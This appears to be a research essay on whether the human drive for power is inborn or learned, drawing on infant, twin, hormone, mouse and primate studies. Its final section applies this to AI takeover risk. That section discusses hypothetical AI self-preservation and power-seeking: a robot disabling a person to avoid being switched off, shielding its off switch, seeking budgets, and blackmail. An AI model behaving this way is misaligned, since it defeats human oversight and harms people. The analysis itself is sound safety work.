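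Other expectations are harder to trace to squabbles at home. Pun and colleagues found in 2016 that infants from about six months old expect a member of a larger group to win, which is earlier than Thomsen's infants responded to size. According to *Infants infer third-party social dominance relationships based on visual access*, infants of 9 to 12 months expect an agent to win if its allies can see the conflict, but have no such expectation if a barrier blocks the allies' view.

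Mascaro and Csibra (2012), in *Representation of stable social dominance relations by human infants*, tested whether infants expect a winner to keep winning. In one animation, two characters of similar size approached a series of identical objects, and the same character took each one after a brief face-off. When the two then competed for a new object, 15-month-olds, and less clearly 12-month-olds, expected the earlier winner to win again. The older infants also expected a character that had chased another out of an enclosure to beat it when the two later competed for objects.

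These expectations applied only to pairs that the infants had seen together. If A had beaten B and B had beaten C, the infants did not expect A to beat C. Mascaro and Csibra inferred that infants think of dominance as a relationship between two agents rather than a property of one of them. An infant who thinks like this could want to beat a particular rival without any concept of high rank in a group.

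### Expecting dominance and wanting it

Infants can expect the bigger block to win without wanting to dominate anyone themselves, just as they expect unsupported objects to fall without wanting to fall. The expectation may be even more useful to a timid child than to a bold one, because it helps her judge when to give way. Lukowski, Thomsen and Sarnecka point out that infants must also apply what they know about rank to their own behaviour, for instance when they decide whom to approach.

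Babies have shown little sign of being drawn to dominance. In a preliminary test for *Infants prefer a trustworthy person*, they showed no preference between more and less dominant-looking faces. *Toddlers’ sensitivity to dominance traits from faces* describes the same result in earlier work with seven- and eight-month-olds. This is only weak evidence against an inborn drive, because the preliminary test had just 17 infants in each comparison, and a baby who wants to be dominant might have no reason to prefer looking at dominant people.

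If the expectation is inborn, it supports the possibility that people seek rank as a means because they are born expecting it to bring them something. A child who wants a toy and expects bigger children to get toys has a reason to want to be big, or to have a big friend, even if she doesn't like dominance for its own sake.

Thomsen cites observations from the 1970s that toddlers form dominance hierarchies of their own, similar to those of other primates. *Correlations between social dominance orientation and political attitudes reflect common genetic underpinnings* (Kleppestø, Czajkowski and colleagues, 2019) also mentions early reports of stable hierarchies among infants in daycare.

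But a hierarchy can form even if nobody wants rank. Suppose three children, Anna, Ben and Cal, all want the same toy truck, and Anna is the strongest and Cal the weakest. After a few scuffles, Ben stops challenging Anna, and Cal stops challenging either of them. An observer would record a stable ranking, although each child only wanted the truck. If Anna took Ben's truck while an identical one lay beside her, and dropped it as soon as he gave it up, that would be better evidence that she wanted dominance. Even then, she might find a truck more interesting when somebody else is playing with it.

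Children recognise subtler signs of rank much later. *Infants' representation of social hierarchies in absence of physical dominance* cites studies in which children inferred status by age three from who makes decisions, at four or five from who imitates whom, and only at five or six from posture and gaze. If an inborn reward responds to these subtler signs, either it matures slowly or children first have to learn what the signs mean.

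### Twins who lead

Researchers also look for an inborn drive by testing whether genetic differences between people affect their ambition. They usually compare identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Suppose scores on a measure of leadership correlate at 0.30 between identical twins and 0.15 between fraternal twins. If upbringing makes both kinds of twins equally similar, the gap of 0.15 reflects half the genetic contribution. Genes then account for 2 × 0.15, or 30%, of the variation in scores.

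Arvey, Rotundo and colleagues (2006) arrived at that figure in *The determinants of leadership role occupancy* by studying 119 pairs of identical twins and 94 pairs of fraternal twins, all men born in Minnesota between 1961 and 1964. Each man's score combined the highest position he had held at work, from group leader to company president, with the number of professional associations in which he had been a leader. The other 70% of the variation came from experiences the twins did not share and from measurement error. Growing up in the same family seemed to have little influence.

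Estimates from twin studies depend on assumptions (Dawes, 2020). This one overstates the genetic contribution if parents and teachers treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect leadership.

Holding a leadership position is also a poor measure of wanting one. Arvey and colleagues asked the same men whether they sought to lead groups, organise other people and be "in command". Their answers correlated at 0.33 with the leadership score, so the desire to lead accounted for only about 11% of the variation in having led. Measurement error would make the correlation look weaker than it is. But the correlation may also arise partly because being a manager makes some men want to lead.

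Kleppestø and colleagues measured social dominance orientation, a person's general support for hierarchy between groups, in 1,987 Norwegian twins. Genes accounted for 37% of the variation in how much people wanted some groups to dominate others, and 24% of the variation in a milder preference for inequality. An earlier study of 394 pairs of German twins found almost no genetic influence, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

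This attitude also differs from personal ambition. A trade union leader may want great power but oppose hierarchy between groups, and someone who supports such a hierarchy may not want to run anything. Kleppestø and colleagues found that the genetic influences on the attitude overlapped considerably with those on views about immigration, punishment and foreign aid, so their study may have measured a political outlook more than a drive.

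### The search for genes

In *Born to Lead* (2013), De Neve and colleagues reported that people with a particular variant of CHRNB3, a gene for a receptor on nerve cells, were more likely to hold leadership roles, and they found the same association in a second sample. According to SNPedia, a wiki about genetic variants, people with two copies of one version had about 1.5 times the odds of being leaders. SNPedia lists no later replication.

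Song, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Genetics, leadership position, and well-being*, ran what was then the largest genome-wide search for influences on leadership. Their main sample was 248,640 people of European ancestry in UK Biobank, a British research database, of whom about 17% had jobs that involved managing others. They also scored how much management each person's job demanded. They found nine places in the genome where variants were associated with one of these measures. Only one was associated with holding a leadership position. The other eight were associated with the job's management demands, one of them only in women.

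All these effects were tiny. Common variants together accounted for between 3% and 9% of the variation in who held leadership positions. A score that combined many variants explained only 0.04% of the variation in a separate sample, after adjustment for age and sex. People in the top fifth of scores had 1.22 times the odds of holding a leadership position compared with people in the bottom fifth.

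If SNPedia's figure were right, one variant would make more difference than being in the top rather than the bottom fifth on a score drawn from the whole genome. A common variant with so large an effect should have stood out in Song's sample, but CHRNB3 is not among the nine places. That list doesn't directly test De Neve's variant, but it makes the original claim look much too strong.

### How genes could act without a drive

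Even a perfect estimate of heritability would not show that the genome specifies a desire for power. Suppose everyone wants power equally, and only for the salary it brings. Suppose also that people prefer tall leaders, that height accounts for 30% of the variation in who leads, and that genes account for 80% of the variation in height. If genes affect leadership in no other way, its heritability will be 0.8 × 0.3, or 24%, even though nobody has a gene for ambition. De Neve and colleagues' twin estimate was also 24%.

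Genes for height could change how much people want power. Under the temporal-difference rule, the value of a contest depends on how often a reward follows it. If the prize is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, a tall girl who wins 80% of her contests will come to value them at about 0.72, while a small girl who wins 20% will value them at about 0.18. An identical twin of either girl would be the same height and would probably learn to value contests about as much. A twin study would then find that the desire to compete is heritable, although the genes determined only the girls' height.

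Song and colleagues' results show which traits might work in this way. A genetic correlation measures how far the same genetic variants influence two traits, and its square gives the share of genetic variation that they have in common:

| Trait | Genetic correlation with holding a leadership position | Shared genetic variation |
|---|---|---|
| **Tolerance of risk** | 0.40 | 16% |
| **Intelligence** | 0.20 | 4% |
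| **Height** | 0.11 | about 1% |

Height therefore matters much less in reality than in the example. Willingness to take risks matters more, and it would help someone compete for a post whatever her reason for wanting it. The correlation with extraversion was 0.51, but this estimate was so uncertain that the true figure could be anywhere from near zero to near one. These traits leave much of the genetic variation unexplained, and some of the rest could still reflect differences in the desire for rank. Twin studies would also miss a drive that everyone had to the same degree.

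### Testosterone

Hormone trials avoid some of these difficulties, because researchers can change adults' hormone levels without changing their height, intelligence or history. In a trial published in 2018, Gideon Nave and colleagues gave 243 men either testosterone gel or a placebo. The men who received testosterone more strongly preferred brands associated with high social rank to others of similar quality. They also liked products more than the placebo group did when the description emphasised status, but not when it emphasised power.

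Choosing a brand takes no strength or skill, so testosterone seems to have changed what the men wanted. It doesn't seem to have simply made them more aggressive. In a 2016 bargaining study by Jean-Claude Dreher and colleagues, men given testosterone punished unfair offers more but also rewarded generous ones more.

But people learn which brands are prestigious, so the hormone must have acted on a value that experience had already attached to the brands. It could do so whether the underlying desire for status was inborn or learned. Similarly, a drug that made people crave their favourite dish more would not show that they were born liking it. These trials are therefore better evidence that biology affects how strongly people seek status than that genes specify what they seek.

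### Mice in a tube

Researchers can intervene more precisely in mice. In the tube test, two mice enter a narrow tube from opposite ends, and the one that makes the other back out wins. Zhou and colleagues reported in 2017 that some cells in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region near the front of the brain, become active when a mouse exerts effort in this test. Activating the region with light made mice win immediately, and inhibiting it made them lose.

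A mouse might win because it wants victory more, gives up less easily or can push harder. *Regulation of social interaction in mice by a frontostriatal circuit* repeated the stimulation and found that it made mice push more often. Low-ranking mice also tended to rise in rank. More frequent pushing suggests greater effort or persistence, but it doesn't show whether the mouse wants to win or only to reach the other end of the tube.

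The same paper found that low-ranking mice need a pathway from a neighbouring part of the prefrontal cortex in order to start pushing a dominant opponent. Stimulating this pathway did not make mice push more, so it may help a mouse take on a stronger rival without being enough to create the urge to do so.

*Glutamatergic projections from the substantia nigra pars reticulata* reports that activating certain cells in this midbrain region also raised mice's rank in the tube test. The region helps control movement, so the rise in rank is weak evidence that these cells represent a desire for rank.

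Experience changes these circuits. According to *Dynamic influences on the neural encoding of social valence*, winning alters the connections from the mediodorsal thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, to the prefrontal cortex in a way that reinforces dominant behaviour. Nelson, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Molecular and neural control of social hierarchy by forebrain-thalamocortical circuit*, studied contests between unfamiliar male mice and found that a related circuit becomes stronger in high-ranking males and weaker in low-ranking ones. Such changes can affect rank as well as result from it. *Prefrontal Cortex and Social Cognition in Mouse and Man* describes an experiment in which strengthening connections between prefrontal cells raised a mouse's rank and weakening them lowered it.

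So mice seem to have an inborn mechanism that makes them persist more after winning. A better test of whether they want dominance would be whether they work for the chance to defeat a weaker mouse when victory brings no food, mate or way out of a tube. If stimulating the prefrontal cells made them work harder for that chance, the cells would probably affect how much mice want to win.

A child could similarly be born ready to notice who gives way, with a bold temperament and a brain that makes her more persistent after each success. She would probably win more often than other children, discover what winning brings and come to want it. That would be enough to explain ambition in adulthood without an inborn reward for rank. The evidence is also consistent with a separate reward for seeing a rival submit, but doesn't require one. The case for an inborn desire for power itself is weaker still,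 because neither what babies saw on the platform nor what mice did in the tube resembles adult forms of power such as control over a budget.

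## Dominance in other species and in egalitarian societies

In a 2019 argument with Stuart Russell about the coffee-fetching robot, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Yann LeCun claimed that instrumental subgoals are much weaker than hardwired objectives. He asked how else one could explain the lack of domination in "non-social animals, such as orangutans". If seeing that power is useful were enough to make an animal want it, clever species such as orangutans should be among the most domineering.

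He seems to reason that an orangutan is clever enough to see what it could gain by dominating others, but doesn't try. If so, chimpanzees probably compete for rank because of an inborn drive, and people may have one too.

LeCun and Anthony Zador gave more examples in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a Scientific American opinion piece about whether AI might take over. They wrote that female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, whereas males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Male orangutans occasionally fight over females, who do not seek dominance. LeCun and Zador concluded that dominance-seeking is more closely correlated with testosterone than with intelligence.

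### What male orangutans do

Some adult male orangutans are "flanged", meaning very large, with broad cheek pads and a loud long call. Others remain smaller and unflanged, sometimes for years. Males fight fairly often. *Possible Male Infanticide in Wild Orangutans and a Re-evaluation of Infanticide Risk* reports that at Gunung Palung in Borneo, 81% of the males that researchers had followed for at least five days had wounds from other orangutans. Males often have bent or missing fingers and toes where rivals have bitten them.

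Male orangutans have a lot to fight over. On Sumatra, the dominant flanged male in an area can nearly monopolize mating. According to *Variation in developmental arrest among male orangutans*, if his flanged rivals call to attract females, he is likely to hear them and chase them away. If they keep quiet, they have to search for females, and they are less mobile than unflanged males. On Borneo, *Reproductive success of Bornean orangutan males* estimates that flanged males father at least 90% of infants.

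Competition also increases when the top position is open. At Suaq on Sumatra, food is plentiful, hierarchies are fairly stable and male orangutans rarely fight. But *Active self-treatment of a facial wound with a biologically active plant* describes a period with no clearly dominant male, when a newly flanged male called Rakus got into calling contests and fights with other flanged males, apparently trying to take the top position.

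So LeCun's premise is false for male orangutans, though it may hold for females. But the males' behaviour is not good evidence for instrumental reasoning either. *Beyond Dimorphism* attributes the size of flanged males to selection through intense competition for mates. If selection shaped their bodies for fighting, it probably shaped their willingness to fight as well.

### Why a solitary animal has little use for rank

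The larger problem with LeCun's argument is that orangutans mostly live alone. The review of human dominance by Zeng, Joey Cheng and Joseph Henrich explains why animals in groups form ranks, using a model called the Hawk-Dove game. Two animals want the same food. A Hawk fights for all of it, while a Dove shares with another Dove but gives way to a Hawk. Suppose the food is worth 4 and losing a fight costs 10. Two Hawks are equally likely to win, so each gets (4 − 10)/2 = −3 on average. An animal's average results are:

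| | Opponent is a Hawk | Opponent is a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −3 | 4 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 2 |

If each animal had to play the same role for life, selection would produce a population with 40% Hawks, in which both types average 1.2. Animals that can switch roles do better with a rule such as "whoever arrives first plays Hawk, and the other plays Dove". Animals that follow this rule never fight, and each averages 2 if it arrives first half the time. If the rule is instead that the larger animal plays Hawk, the smaller one gets nothing, but that is still better than fighting an opponent that won't back down.

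Ranks like these settle disputes between animals that meet repeatedly. An orangutan that feeds alone has nobody to take fruit from and gains nothing from being feared. Selection would therefore give it little desire for rank, and it would not want rank either if it reasoned perfectly about its own interests. The innate and instrumental theories both predict this indifference to rank, so it can't show that the instrumental theory is weak.

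LeCun and Zador are more convincing when they separate dominance from intelligence. The term "pecking order" comes from research on chickens in the 1920s, and hens aren't thought to make long-term plans. Spotted hyenas also have strict hierarchies, in which a cub usually takes a rank just below its mother's. Among African savannah elephants, older females tend to dominate younger ones, although these elephants are presumably about as intelligent as the Asian elephants in LeCun and Zador's example. Animals can evidently form hierarchies without much reasoning, but this doesn't show that reasoning has little effect on animals capable of it.

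Their claim about testosterone is less convincing. Male elephants and orangutans have more testosterone than females, but they also have more to gain from winning, so these examples don't show which explanation is right. Female bonobos often outrank males, partly by forming alliances, and female hyenas generally outrank the males that join their clans. Adult females in these two species do not generally have more testosterone than adult males, though exposure to male hormones before birth may make hyenas more aggressive.

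A better test would put an intelligent animal in a situation where high rank has just become useful. Suppose a zoo housed several female orangutans together and supplied their favourite fruit through one small opening, so that a female whom the others avoided could eat first. If they clearly understood this advantage but never competed for it, LeCun would have much better evidence. If they started competing as soon as they saw how the feeder worked, and stopped once keepers scattered fruit around the enclosure, the competition would probably come from reasoning. A learned drive to compete would fade more slowly, and an innate one should persist.

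Researchers might still disagree about what the result meant. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm reconstructs the common ancestor of humans and the African apes, and he treats behaviour that appears only in unusual captive settings as part of the apes' evolved potential. By that reasoning, orangutans that began competing in a zoo could be showing an old disposition. Boehm also bases much of his reconstruction on chimpanzees rather than bonobos, though both are equally close relatives of humans, partly because chimpanzees are better studied and he knows them first-hand.

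### Foragers who restrain their leaders

Human history resembles this experiment in some ways, because people have lived both in small bands, where a leader gained little, and in states, where a ruler could gain a great deal. Boehm thinks that nearly everyone lived in egalitarian bands until about 12,000 years ago. Today's mobile hunter-gatherers make decisions by consensus, and the men treat one another as equals. Such equality might suggest that people have no inborn desire for dominance.

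Boehm (1993) draws the opposite conclusion in *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*. He argues that egalitarian societies still have a hierarchy, but one in which followers dominate their leaders. If a skilled hunter starts giving orders or keeping too much meat, the others criticise or ridicule him. If that fails, they may drive him out of the band or, in extreme cases, kill him. Usually the threat is enough. Boehm surveyed hundreds of egalitarian bands and tribes and found that the people they had to restrain were nearly always men, including group leaders, shamans and good hunters.

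He takes this as evidence of an inborn drive because people would not have to keep watching for would-be leaders and restraining them if nobody wanted to dominate. He believes that such people appear in every egalitarian society sooner or later. In his view, people have inborn tendencies to dominate, to submit and to resent being dominated. Foragers who help to restrain others also give up their own chance to rule, because they dislike submitting more than they want to rule.

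According to Zeng's review, physical aggression peaks at age two or three across cultures and starts to decline at four or five, and in middle childhood children increasingly follow their society's norms. This fits the view that societies restrain a tendency children already have. But toddlers may only be fighting over toys, and older children may stop because they have learned that hitting gets them into trouble.

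The same ambiguity affects Boehm's evidence. He says openly that nobody can yet read such dispositions from the genome, so he infers them from behaviour. But people who simply respond to incentives would behave in much the same way. Suppose a band has ten men, none with any special liking for command, and that each has a 1% chance per year of seeing an opportunity that makes seizing control look worthwhile. The chance that at least one of them sees such an opportunity within 20 years is

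1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.87

People would then keep trying to lead even without an inborn drive for power. A skilled hunter or a feared shaman also has more to bargain with than other people, which would help explain why such men try more often.

Who holds power also changes with circumstances. Von Rueden and Jaeggi (2016) note in *Men’s status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* that some foragers on the west coast of North America lived in dense, settled communities and had chiefs. Foragers in western North America were also more likely to let men have several wives where people privately owned good river-fishing sites. Someone who controls such a site can exclude others in a way that a nomadic hunter cannot. Among the Agta of the Philippines, women hunt wild boar, and Boehm reports that they have a major say in decisions.

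These patterns support the incentive account, but they don't rule out an inborn drive. To tell the two explanations apart, anthropologists would need to know how often people try to dominate others when they can expect to gain nothing by it, or when they are likely to be killed for it. Reports of men whose groups stopped them from dominating rarely record what the men expected to happen.

David Erdal and Andrew Whiten argue that foragers' resistance weakens the hierarchy but doesn't reverse it, since egalitarian societies still have leaders. Boehm replies that groups can safely have useful leaders because they watch them so closely. Either way, his evidence supports a widespread dislike of being dominated better than it supports a widespread desire to dominate. In Neri and Rommeswinkel's card game, too, more players disliked interference than wanted power. But foragers also have practical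 reasons to resist a bully, since he may take their food or their wives.

### Status and number of children

If status brought little benefit in forager bands, selection would have done little to favour a desire for it during most of human history. Von Rueden and Jaeggi tested whether status has less effect on reproduction among foragers than in other societies. They combined 288 statistical results from 46 studies of men in 33 nonindustrial societies. Their measures of status were physical strength and size, hunting ability, wealth and political influence. They compared these with men's success in finding mates, their wives' age and health, the number of children they had, and how many of those children survived.

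Overall, the association between status and reproductive success was 0.19, on a scale that is close to an ordinary correlation when values are small. It varied little with how people got their food:

| | Number of results | Association |
|---|---|---|
| **Foragers** | 64 | 0.18 |
| **Small-scale gardeners** | 108 | 0.17 |
| **Farmers with ploughs or similar technology** | 101 | 0.18 |
| **Herders** | 15 | 0.29 |

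The herders' figure comes from only 15 results, and the differences were not statistically significant. High-status men therefore seem to have had a reproductive advantage even in relatively egalitarian societies. The link between status and surviving children was about a third weaker in monogamous societies than in polygynous ones. Status was also more closely related to how many mates and children men had than to whether their children survived.

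In other primates, the association between a male's rank and his mating success was 0.80, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.66. Rank would account for about 44% of the variation in mating success, whereas status accounts for about 4% of the variation in men's reproductive success. The comparison is rough because the human figure includes several outcomes besides mating, but it suggests that selection for rank has been considerably weaker in humans than in many other primates.

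Von Rueden and Jaeggi conclude that their results are consistent with an evolved basis for seeking status. The results show that selection could have favoured a desire for status, but not that it did. Healthy men may both hunt better and have more children, and a man with many relatives may gain influence because of them. Most of the measures record traits that tend to bring status rather than status itself, and men may have sought status only as a means to other things.

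Von Rueden and Jaeggi also suggest that selection may have favoured an ability to adjust ambition to one's strength or intelligence. A strong boy might then become more competitive than his weaker brother, even if both inherited the same ability. If so, the incentive and inborn accounts are partly compatible, because people would inherit a way of responding to incentives.

### Fear and admiration

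Much of what people gain from status comes from prestige. Zeng's review explains prestige as an exchange. A hunter can teach his skill without losing it, so people who want to learn from him defer to him in return for being allowed to stay close. People approach someone with prestige but tend to avoid someone who relies on dominance. In some groups, a person's dominance is barely correlated with their prestige.

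Dominance and prestige may both lead to more children. In a new analysis of von Rueden and Jaeggi's data, Zeng and colleagues used physical strength and size as a sign of dominance and hunting success as a sign of prestige. The association with the number of surviving children was 0.18 for strength and size and 0.30 for hunting success. But a man's size can also bring him prestige, since people may want a strong man as a leader or ally. *A meta-analysis of the association between male dimorphism and fitness outcomes* found that masculine traits, taken together, predicted men's mating success but not how many children they had, though it had much less data on children.

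Field studies link prestige, which does not rely on fear, to reproductive success. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, both dominant and prestigious men have more children within marriage than other men of their age, but only prestige is associated with lower mortality among those children, according to *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project*. *Polygyny without wealth* describes a study that asked BaYaka foragers in central Africa to give gifts. Men who received more gifts were more likely to have several wives, and men with several wives had more children for their age.

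Chimpanzees and bonobos both form dominance hierarchies, so humans probably inherited some of the psychology behind them. Zeng and colleagues point out that a proud person's posture resembles a chimpanzee's threat display, and that an ashamed person crouches much as a submissive ape does. But in their account, prestige, the status that comes from being admired, depends on learning skills from others, which is far more important to humans than to other apes. We can therefore learn little about where the human desire for admiration comes from by studying a chimpanzee's interest in rank.

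Open bullying is rare among adults, but humans may still have an ape's drive for dominance. People can leave a group, refuse to cooperate or join forces against a bully, and weapons make even a strong man easy to kill. This makes dominance less rewarding, so people might use it less even if they wanted it just as much.

Psychologists disagree about how much dominance still helps people gain influence. In 2020, Patrick Durkee and colleagues used questionnaires in several large societies and found that dominance had little or no effect once they allowed for prestige. Cheng and colleagues replied that the questions described influence in words that made people think of prestige. Cheng and Henrich worked on both this reply and the review, so the review is not a neutral account of the dispute. Direct observation does support Cheng and colleagues to some extent. Patricia Hawley watched pairs of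 German children aged 8 to 11 with an attractive new toy. Some got to play with it by helping or giving advice, and others did equally well by grabbing it or by pushing or insulting their partner.

People who enjoy it when nervous colleagues fall silent may have inherited part of that pleasure from an ancestor humans share with chimpanzees. Ape behaviour is much weaker evidence that the desire to be asked for advice is innate.

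## What each answer would imply for AI

In a Scientific American article, LeCun and Zador argued that natural selection gave animals survival instincts, which can lead to a drive to dominate others. In their view, AI systems did not have to survive in that way, so they lack these instincts and will serve whatever goals people give them. The article compares intelligence to horns, which can help an animal dominate others without making it want to.

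In 2018 the psychologist Steven Pinker similarly denied that any law turns intelligent agents into conquerors, and offered women as an example of an advanced intelligence that evolved without this defect. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) extends this argument. Living things must keep rebuilding themselves or die, so they evolved drives to seek resources and avoid danger. Heylighen thinks competition for resources produced pecking orders in animals and the pursuit of wealth, power and status in people. A language model has no body to maintain. If its electricity fails, it stops and does nothing to restore the supply. People keep the models they find useful, so AI faces pressure to please its users, sometimes to the point of flattery.

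This reassuring argument depends on the idea that only evolution could produce a drive to dominate. Turner pointed out in his review of LeCun and Zador's article that this doesn't follow, even if evolution did give humans such a drive. The argument also depends on people seeking power mainly because of an inborn drive. If they partly reason their way to seeking it, an AI that reasons well could do the same.

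### Russell's reply and LeCun's safeguards

Russell replied in 2019 that a machine could be dangerous without any drive for power. In this version of his coffee example, a person might switch the robot off before it fetches the coffee, and the robot can press a button that disables the person. A robot rewarded only for fetching the coffee does best to press the button, however small the risk of being switched off.

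Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the person has a 1% chance of switching the robot off. The robot can expect 0.99 if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button that disables the person. It therefore gains 0.01 by pressing the button, even though its designers never mentioned survival or dominance.

LeCun answered that nobody competent would give a powerful machine such a bare objective. With a penalty of 0.05 for harming someone, pressing the button would be worth only 0.95, so the robot would leave the person alone. He compared leaving out such a penalty to building cars without brakes. He also thought designers could add new terms to the objective whenever a machine misbehaved, much as education and laws shape human behaviour. If that failed, they could use a second machine built to stop the first.

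A penalty like this must be larger than the robot's expected loss from being switched off. If the task were worth 100, a 1% risk of being switched off would lower the robot's expected reward by 1, and a penalty of 0.05 would no longer deter it. The penalty must also cover the right actions. Zador, who took LeCun's side, said that an all-powerful robot wouldn't need to kill anyone, because it could put a force field around its off switch. Russell pointed out that people also want to prevent robots from making themselves impossible to switch off, which a rule against harming people would not do. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a perfectly specified safety goal should minimize the danger from instrumental goals, but specifying goals correctly is an unsolved problem.

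LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped choosing content to maximise clicks and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell took this as proof that a company had given a powerful system the wrong objective. LeCun thought it showed that people correct such mistakes. Both descriptions fit, but Facebook's software could not resist the correction, so the example doesn't show what would happen with a machine that could resist it.

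Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher also in the discussion, concluded that the dispute came down to whether people could handle the mismatch between a machine's objectives and human values. He suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. By then, the debate was largely no longer about evolution. LeCun's safeguards are meant for machines that might seek power as a means, and would be unnecessary if only machines with an evolutionary history could do so.

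### An argument from usefulness

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has made a related reply to the reassuring inference. He points out that the main argument for expecting AI to seek power is based on the usefulness of power for most objectives, not on the fact that humans seek it. The argument concludes that an AI with the wrong objectives would have a reason, unintended by its designers, to gain power. Proof that human ambition is entirely inborn would remove an illustration of this argument but would not undermine its premises.

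Carlsmith also considers the objection that most people aren't very ambitious. He answers that how much power people seek depends on how much effort it takes and how likely they are to succeed. Hardly anyone devotes their life to building a billion-dollar company, because they would probably fail. But most people would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. An AI that could gain power that easily might seek it even if its goals were no more ambitious than an ordinary person's.

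The argument covers only some AI systems. Tarsney applies it to artificial agents, which he describes roughly as systems that have goals and beliefs about the outside world and do whatever they believe will best achieve those goals. Even a system that plans in this way might never consider seeking power. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid and wrongly sends all the electricity to one town during storms. It might plan this skilfully without considering hacking into other computers. Training might produce such a system, since developers will penalise any power-seeking they see. But Carlsmith thinks this could be hard, because the system would have to keep overlooking plans that it knew enough to recognise as useful.

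Heylighen objects that real intelligence doesn't work by searching for whatever best serves a single goal. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns faces 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences. No computer could examine them all, and the real world offers far more possibilities. A language model avoids this search by choosing steps that seem plausible given the human writing it learned from. If someone asks for a plan to produce as many paperclips as possible, it won't suggest using people as raw material, because hardly anything people write would make that a plausible next step. Heylighen concludes that no AI could carry out an open-ended plan to acquire power or remove every obstacle.

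Chess also suggests the opposite conclusion, that an agent has more reason to collect generally useful means when it can't foresee everything. Players can't see to the end of the game, so they try to capture pieces and control the centre of the board, which usually helps whatever happens later. Samuelson and Swinkels give a similar explanation of why selection would reward animals for acts whose benefits the animals can't foresee. An AI wouldn't need to list every obstacle to notice that money and computing power usually help.

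Heylighen himself gives an example of an AI that seeks influence without any drive for it. To help a user who is about to lose his job, the AI looks for evidence with which to blackmail his boss. Heylighen expects developers to prevent such obvious wrongdoing through training. That is plausible, but it means that the AI's good behavior depends on training, because lacking an evolved drive is not enough to ensure it.

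Thorstad is more persuasive when he argues that models absorb ordinary human values along with human knowledge. An AI that cared about honesty and other people's welfare would have reasons not to seize power, just as he has reasons not to rob a bank. But people also write about their ambitions and publish admiring biographies of conquerors. A model that learns human motives from text could learn ambition too, whether the writers were born ambitious, reasoned their way to ambition or learned it.

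### Why each origin supports more than one conclusion

If evolution built the desire for power into people, human history is weak evidence about whether reasoning alone leads people to seek power. A conqueror might have wanted to rule even if he saw no use for it. This would help LeCun and Zador's case, because humans would no longer be evidence that intelligent agents reason their way to seeking power.

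If the human drive for power is innate, natural selection made people want power for its own sake because power once helped their ancestors leave surviving offspring. The danger is that training might do something similar to an AI. The computer scientists David Ackley and Michael Littman reportedly saw a simple case of this in a simulation where evolving creatures could hide from predators among trees. The creatures became so attracted to trees that, once past reproductive age, they would starve rather than leave them.

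AI developers can watch for an unwanted motive, such as a love of power, and deliberately train against it, which natural selection could not do. The human case would therefore show that an optimisation process can turn a useful means into a final goal, but not how often this happens when someone is trying to prevent it.

If people instead seek power because they reason that it will help them reach other goals, their behavior is direct evidence for instrumental convergence, since many people with very different goals pursue money and political office. It would then hardly matter that AI did not evolve, because the human motive would not have come from evolution.

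The same evidence suggests that power-seeking is usually moderate, because rivals, laws and other goals restrain it. An AI might go further if it were harder to punish or cared about fewer things. Designers could weaken an instrumental desire for power by making power less useful, for example by giving a system short tasks and all the resources it needs. This would do little to change a system that wanted power for its own sake.

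If people learn to want power because it has often brought them other rewards, AI training becomes the main concern. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, warns that intrinsification could turn an AI's instrumental goals, such as making money or gaining power, into permanent ones. For example, an AI trained to find its way out of mazes may learn to look for green arrows if one marks every exit. If it does, it will ignore the exit and go to the arrow when developers later put the arrow somewhere else. Similarly, an AI trained on thousands of business tasks, nearly all of which are easier with a larger budget, might learn to seek larger budgets even when a task does not require one.

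A learned goal could last longer in an AI than in a person. Under the temporal-difference rule, a girl's desire for influence fades once influence stops bringing her help. Heylighen notes that a language model's internal connections stay fixed after training. A model that had learned to value larger budgets during training would not unlearn this when larger budgets stopped helping.

Developers control an AI's rewards much more closely than parents control a child's. They could reward a system for asking permission and for giving up resources when it finishes a task. If experience can make power a final goal, it might also make returning control to people a final goal. On the learning view, both the danger and the remedy therefore depend on what developers reward.

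### Whether training resembles evolution or a lifetime

It is not obvious whether AI training corresponds to human evolution or to learning within a person's lifetime. A finished AI system is like a newborn on the first analogy and like an adult on the second.

Quintin Pope, who developed shard theory with Turner, argues against the evolution analogy. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) responds to the prediction that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead, as human abilities did when people began to build civilisations. In his account, the animals in a single generation collectively go through many billions of steps of learning, then die. Everything they learned is lost, and selection only slightly changes the balance of inherited traits in the next generation.

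In Pope's view, human abilities took off when culture allowed people to pass on part of what they had learned, which would otherwise have been lost. AI training already retains learning, because each step adjusts the network itself and the next step builds on the result. AI developers have no similar loss to fix, so Pope sees no reason to expect the same leap.

Pope's argument is about abilities, but the difference he describes also matters for motives. Natural selection can affect what a person wants only through the genes that help build her brain, which is why Turner doubted that it could specify a desire for power. Training, by contrast, changes the network that makes the AI's decisions, so a reward can directly strengthen a tendency to seek power, much as praise might strengthen a child's.

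In *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Pope denies the human case supports anyone's side, including his own. Pope imagines a bizarre car company that uses landmines as hubcaps, and argues that we could learn nothing about ordinary car makers from its accidents. Mowshowitz answers that if such a company dominated the market, people could learn something from that. Evolution, similarly, produced the most capable minds so far.

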